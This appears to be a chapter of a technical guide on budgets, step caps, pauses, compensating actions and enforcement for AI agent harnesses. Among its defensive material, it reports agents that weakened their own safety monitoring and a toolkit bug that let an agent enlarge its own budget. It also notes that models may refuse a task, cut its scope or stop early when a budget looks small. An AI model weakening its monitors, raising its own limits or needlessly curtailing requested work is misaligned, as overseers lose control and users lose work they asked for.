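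Suppose a team has records of 1,000 successful runs of the same kind. Half cost less than $2, 95% cost less than $8, 99% cost less than $15, and the most expensive cost $40. A ceiling just above $40 would have let every run finish, while a ceiling of $15 would have stopped ten of them.

Lowering the ceiling from $40 to $15 saves $25 on every runaway that would have reached $40. If a success is worth $20, the ten false aborts per 1,000 successes lose $200, ignoring what those runs would still have spent. The lower ceiling therefore saves money overall if there are more than eight such runaways per 1,000 successes. If a success is worth $500, there must be more than 200.

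The largest acceptable loss then sets an upper limit on the ceiling. If the team can afford to lose $50 on a run, and the harness reserves the cost of every call, any ceiling up to $50 will do. If recorded spending lags by a minute and the agent can spend $10 a minute, the ceiling can be at most $40. If the acceptable loss is only $10, between 1% and 5% of successful runs will cost more than that. The team can accept those false aborts, split the task into cheaper parts, or decide that this kind of task isn't worth giving to an agent.

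A daily ceiling for all runs can be much closer to average spending, in proportion, than a ceiling for a single run, because the differences between runs partly cancel out. Suppose the team makes 500 runs a day, with an average cost of $3 and a standard deviation of $5. If the runs are independent, the daily total averages $1,500, with a standard deviation of 5 × √500, or about $112. A ceiling of $2,000 is more than four standard deviations above that average. Without a daily ceiling, 500 runs with a $40 ceiling each could spend $20,000.

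The daily ceiling also catches problems that affect every run slightly. If a change to the prompt doubled the cost of each run, hardly any run would reach $40, but the total would reach $2,000 two thirds of the way through the day's runs. Busy days and slow services affect many runs at once, so past daily totals are a better guide to the spread than the square-root formula.

AWS recommends a similar scheme, in which the system checks per-cycle, per-task and per-day limits before each call, but it doesn't suggest values. The next table uses the values from this example, with $5 for a cycle, which here means one pass through the agent's loop. The last column assumes the inflated Mistral queries cost 57 cents each.

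| Ceiling | Purpose, according to AWS | When the ledger agent would reach it | When the inflated queries would reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 per cycle | Individual runaway loops | Never, with one call per cycle | Never |
| $40 per task | All the work within one user request | After 12 calls, or 3 seconds | Never |
| $2,000 per day | Sustained high use | After 600 calls, or 2.4 minutes | After about 3,500 queries |

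The per-cycle limit stops a single expensive cycle, such as one that sends 50 calls in parallel, but it doesn't stop a loop of low-cost cycles. The per-task limit is the main protection against runaways, provided that "task" means the user's whole request. If every child agent counts as a new task, a request that creates 800 child agents gets a separate allowance for each one.

Unlike the other two limits, a daily ceiling can stop every healthy run because of one faulty agent. If spending reaches the ceiling at ten in the morning, those runs stay stopped for the rest of the day. The limits per task make this less likely, since 50 runs would each have to spend $40 to use up the $2,000. AWS also recommends slowing the agents down as the total approaches the daily limit. In the example, the harness could stop starting new runs at $1,800, a total rarely reached on a normal day, and keep the last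 $200 for runs already in progress.

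## Halting, pausing and handing over

How much harm a limit causes depends on what the harness does when a run reaches it. A daily ceiling reached at ten in the morning, for example, does far less harm if the stopped runs can continue in the afternoon. The harness has four main options.

| Response | What the harness does | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Change of approach | Blocks the action, sends the agent a message and lets the run go on | Repeated calls, exhausted retries |
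| Pause | Saves the run's state and makes no more model calls until someone raises the limit | Step caps, spending ceilings |
| Handover | Passes the task to a person, with notes on what the agent did | Missing permissions, uncertain results |
| End | Stops the run for good and returns whatever is finished | Hopeless tasks, dangerous actions |

Anthropic's hosted agents pause when they reach a spending cap. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) demonstrates this with an agent that researches a market report under a ten-cent cap. The agent paused after spending 12 cents on 11 tool calls. It had not yet written any text, so ending the run there would have wasted the money. It went slightly over the cap because the platform checks the total only between model requests. Avilla then raised the cap to $5, and the agent continued from the same point and finished the report at a total cost of $1.83.

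Even a run that ends permanently should return its finished work and the reason it stopped. Barking Iguana's *Putting Brakes on an Autonomous Agent*, a training exercise for developers, describes an agent that reconciles 300 supplier invoices overnight. If the finance team finds an empty table in the morning, it has to work out what went wrong. The team can act within minutes if it gets a list of the finished invoices, the one in progress and the limit that stopped the run.

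### How the response changes the number

A team should choose the response before it chooses the number, for these reasons:

1. The best value for a limit balances the waste it prevents against the harm its false aborts do.
2. If the harness ends a good run, the harm is the value of the finished task, or the cost of doing the work again.
3. If the harness pauses a good run and later resumes it, the harm is the delay plus the time someone spends reviewing it.
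4. Where a delay and a review cost less than a lost task, the best limit is therefore lower for a pause than for an ending.

The example from the section on spending ceilings shows how large the difference can be. Ceilings of $8, $15 and $40 covered 95%, 99% and all of its 1,000 successful runs. Suppose a review costs $3, including the delay, and the reviewer always decides correctly. The table gives the number of runaways per 1,000 successful runs above which a lower ceiling saves money.

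| Change in the ceiling | Ending runs, success worth $20 | Ending runs, success worth $500 | Pausing runs for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| From $40 to $15 | 8 | 200 | 1.4 |
| From $15 to $8 | 114 | 2,857 | 17 |

Pausing at $15 adds $30 to review the ten good runs that reach that limit, and saves $22 on each runaway, net of its own review. With 50 runaways per 1,000 successes, the best of the three ceilings is $8 if the harness pauses runs. If it ends them instead, the best ceiling is $15 when a success is worth $20 and $40 when it is worth $500. The value of a success doesn't affect the pausing column, because a reviewer who judges correctly never ends a good run.

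Sending the agent a message to change approach is even less disruptive. A harness can reasonably do so after three identical calls, although ending the run at that point would often be a mistake.

### Slow answers and automatic approval

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that someone will review the pause promptly and well. If a run pauses at 1 a.m. with its result due at 8, and nobody looks at it until 9, the pause does as much harm as ending the run. The limit for such a run should be as loose as it would be if the harness ended the run instead of pausing it.

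Tighter limits also lead to more reviews. A team with 500 successful runs a day and an $8 ceiling would have to review about 25 of them, plus the runaways. At five minutes each, the successful runs alone would take about two hours. A $15 ceiling would reduce this to 25 minutes.

Spending and step limits don't restrict how long an agent waits for a person. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that runs in its harness always finish, but the proof excludes runs that are waiting for approval. A pause therefore needs its own deadline and a default action if nobody answers. OpenAI has such a default for security alerts about its agents. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), responders must pause the activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. If a run is already paused, a sensible default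 is to end it at the deadline and keep its files.

Approving every request is worse than answering slowly. If the reviewer recognises a share *a* of runaways, pausing at $15 saves an average of $25 × *a* − $3 per runaway compared with ending runs at $40, so the pause loses money if *a* is below 12%. If the reviewer approves everything, runs can still spend up to $40, and each one that reaches $15 costs $3 more. Without a hard ceiling behind the pause, these runs would have no spending limit.

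Jarmak warns that a stream of nearly identical requests trains people to approve by reflex, and recommends grouping approvals around meaningful decisions. A very tight limit can therefore generate so many requests that it lowers *a* and loses the savings that justified it.

One way to discourage repeated requests is to make each one more expensive than the last. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) does this for agents that ask for extra access rights. It multiplies the price of a new request by:

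1 + *λ* × (sum of 2^(−*age* / *T*) over all earlier requests)

*Age* is the time since an earlier request, *T* is a half-life, and *λ* sets how steeply the price rises. With *λ* = 1 and a half-life of ten minutes, three requests in quick succession multiply the price of the next one by 4. Ten minutes later, the multiplier falls to 2.5. Refused requests count too. If the agent's budget can't cover a request, the request goes to the owner. A harness could price requests for more steps or money in the same way, so that only unusual cases reach a person.

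### What a resumable stop needs

A pause costs only a delay if the run can really continue afterwards. This requires:

- **Saved state.** The conversation isn't enough. The harness also needs the files, the current plan and the results of earlier calls.
- **A record of completed actions.** Jarmak recommends taking the evidence from outside the agent, such as a payment reference, because the agent's own progress notes may be wrong.
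- **Steps that are safe to repeat or reverse.** An idempotency key, described in the section on retry limits, makes many actions safe to repeat.
- **A safe stopping point.** The harness should stop between actions, and not between two actions that only make sense together.

Without saved state, a limit can make a long task impossible. If a task takes 90 minutes and the limit is 60, every new run starts from the beginning and stops at the same place. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this by reserving part of the limit for a handover note. With a 60-minute limit and a five-minute reserve, the agent works for at most 55 minutes, then has up to five minutes to write down what it tried and what remains. Adding the reserve on top would raise the limit to 65 minutes. An emergency kill switch allows no note, because an operator who uses it wants the run to stop at once.

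Many agent frameworks can save a run and resume it later, but resuming can repeat actions. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks without a language model, so any errors came from the frameworks themselves. LangGraph didn't repeat completed work after a planned pause, but it did after a crash. CrewAI repeated completed actions after restoring a run, contrary to its documentation. When several processes resumed the same paused run at once, the approved action usually ran once for each process, so with ten processes a single approval could send a payment ten times. Khan's fix lets the first process claim the approval in a shared database and refuses the others before anything runs.

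Restoring an old copy of the conversation is especially risky. In *ACRFence* (2026), agents took an irreversible action and were then restored from a checkpoint made just before it. They repeated the action in all ten trials, while agents that ran without a restore never did. The low harm from a pause in the table above therefore applies to planned stops between actions. A harness that kills the process and restores it later is likely to duplicate some actions, so it should have a higher limit.

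### A run halted between a debit and a credit

Suppose an agent is moving $500 from account A to account B at another bank, and it reaches its step cap just after the debit. Account A is $500 short, and account B has received nothing. If the run resumes, the harness can send the credit, but if the run ends for good, someone has to refund account A.

The refund is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, database designers use such actions in sagas, which split a long transaction into smaller ones and give each its own compensating action. The right response depends on the last event that the harness recorded:

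| Last recorded event | If the run resumes | If the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| No request sent | Send the debit | Do nothing |
| Debit sent, no reply | Resend it with the same key | Find out whether it happened, and refund A if it did |
| Debit confirmed | Send the credit | Refund A |
| Credit sent, no reply | Resend it with the same key | Find out whether it happened, and refund A only if it never will |
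| Credit confirmed | Mark the transfer as complete | Do nothing |

Missing replies cause the most trouble. If the harness refunds A while the credit is still on its way, both accounts end up with the $500. As with retries, an unanswered request may still have taken effect, so the harness has to treat the outcome as uncertain until the service provides evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls this reconciliation.

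Jarmak tested both approaches by killing a program after it had requested a code merge from a server but before it had recorded the result. On restarting, a simple version requested the merge again and reported success. A more careful version had logged the request before sending it, so it did not send a second one, and instead alerted a person and marked the workflow as failed. The second outcome is safer when the action is a payment, although it looks worse on a dashboard.

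Compensation rarely restores everything. A refund doesn't cancel an overdraft fee charged in the meantime, and nobody can unsend an email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore classifies actions in advance as fully, partly or not compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for those that can't be compensated.

Developers should also specify the compensating action in code beforehand. *Robust Agent Compensation* criticises an earlier system for relying on a language model to find the right action and its inputs, since the model can get either wrong. An agent that has reached its spending ceiling may have no money left for a refund, so the harness should issue the refund from a reserve. Such preparation seems uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and state and found that only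 27 offered any way to roll back.

It is often easier to avoid stopping in the middle. Before the debit, the harness can check that the remaining steps and money cover both the debit and the credit, just as it reserves the cost of a model call. Better still, a single tool can perform the whole transfer, so a step cap can't stop the agent between the two.

### Totals that survive a restart

Resuming a run can defeat its spending limit if the budget resets. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if every step costs at least *c* and the budget *B* is never refilled, a run can take at most *B* / *c* steps. With a $5 budget and a minimum of one cent per step, that is 500 steps. But if the program crashes after every $4 of spending and restarts with a fresh $5, the run can continue forever without reaching the limit.

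The harness should therefore keep its totals in permanent storage. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow a failed stage of a task to send work back to an earlier stage, which gives the stages involved a new set of attempts. If the whole run may do this at most *R* times, the total number of attempts is at most:

(*R* + 1) × (sum of the attempts allowed at each stage)

A run with five stages, three attempts per stage and a repair limit of *R* = 2 can take at most 45 attempts. The harness counts repairs from a permanent log. When the developers removed this log-based count to see whether their tests would detect the change, the test never finished. The limit *R* has to cover the whole run. If each stage had its own limit, two stages could keep sending work back to each other while neither had reached its limit.

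Compaction, like a restart, can reset a count. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown that shows some Claude models how many tokens they have left. After a compaction, the server has no record of how many tokens the earlier conversation used. If an agent has used 100,000 of its 128,000 tokens, the countdown returns to 128,000 unless the developer's program passes on the remaining 28,000.

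Starting a new invocation of an agent can have the same effect. In Barking Iguana's example, Amazon's managed agent loop allows 75 iterations per invocation by default. When a supplier's website failed, the agent tried about 40 times for each of 300 invoices, making about 12,000 failed requests without reaching the cap on any invoice.

The same principle applies when someone raises a limit. In Avilla's demonstration, the new $5 cap included the 12 cents already spent, so the agent had $4.88 left. If each approval granted another $5 instead, ten approvals would allow $50 without anyone having agreed to that total.

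Some limits should reset at each stage of a task, as long as others cover the whole task. In *I2O2I-Nav* (2026), a benchmark in which agents navigate between buildings, the reference agent can replan three times in each stage, which gives it a fair chance at each new one. Limits of 800 actions, 50 model requests and 15 minutes apply to the whole journey.

### Limits outside the agent's reach

In the invoice example, the team first added a line to the prompt telling the agent to stop and report after three failed attempts. This instruction doesn't prevent a fourth call, and the model may not count a slightly different error as a failed attempt. A binding limit needs a program outside the model that counts the calls and blocks any over the limit. Jarmak makes the same point about permissions, since a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of the agent's credentials.

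The counter also has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. An agent that can change its harness's settings could likewise take a routine instruction as permission to weaken a step cap.

*AGIBenchmark* (2026) puts its counter in a proxy, a program that all model requests must pass through. The proxy counts every request and its output tokens, and refuses any request that would exceed a limit. It ignores the agent framework's count of iterations, which may not match the number of requests. Marc Brooker (2026) describes a similar gateway for tools. His example rule limits a refund agent to refunds under $500, whatever its prompt or memory contains.

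Even limits outside the model can fail if nobody checks that they work. All 69 task definitions in Bhardwaj and colleagues' catalogue set a time limit, but the harness checked it only before each attempt. One run with a 120-second limit therefore continued for more than 300 seconds, until an unrelated default stopped it. Fixing this revealed a second mistake. Most of the definitions allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, while a typical turn by a real agent took 48 seconds. The developers now allow 90 seconds per attempt, plus the reserve for the handover note. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a toolkit for agent sessions, accepted negative amounts when a parent agent gave part of its budget to a child, so a parent could use them to increase its own budget.

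### Showing the agent its remaining budget

An agent can't prepare for a limit it can't see. *Task budgets countdown*, from the documentation for Bernstein, a program that runs agents, describes how an agent unaware of its budget starts one more file or tool call just before the program kills it. Bernstein therefore begins each turn with a line giving the tokens, dollars and steps left. Anthropic likewise recommends its countdown for tasks where the model should summarise its findings as the budget runs out, rather than be cut off in the middle of an action.

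Neither document reports measurements, but experiments elsewhere provide some support. Gao and Peng's agents, which saw their remaining turns, cost much less and solved nearly as many issues. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses the remaining budget to choose which line of research an agent should follow. Each line's chance of selection is proportional to its estimated value raised to the power 1 / *r*, where *r* is the share of the budget left. With values of 0.8 and 0.4, the better line has a 67% chance of selection at the start and a 94% chance when a quarter of the budget remains. On questions that required several searches, this method did better with a small budget than independent parallel attempts did with four times as much. The paper criticises methods that only put the budget in the prompt and rely on the model to regulate itself.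 Its result therefore supports using the remaining budget, but not necessarily leaving the decision to the agent.

A countdown can't replace an enforced limit. Anthropic describes its countdown as "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and the model may exceed it to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt. Bernstein gives the agent a countdown and has a separate program kill the run at the limit.

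The countdown also shouldn't always match the limit. Anthropic warns that a model may refuse a task, reduce its scope or stop early if the budget looks too small, and suggests starting with the 99th percentile of measured use. A harness that pauses runs at $8 for review would do little harm to a good run that needs $14, because a reviewer can let it continue. But if the countdown started at $8, the agent might reduce the work to fit and never reach the pause. The countdown should instead start from at least $15, which covers 99% of successful runs in this example, and the harness shouldn't show the agent the $8 review point.
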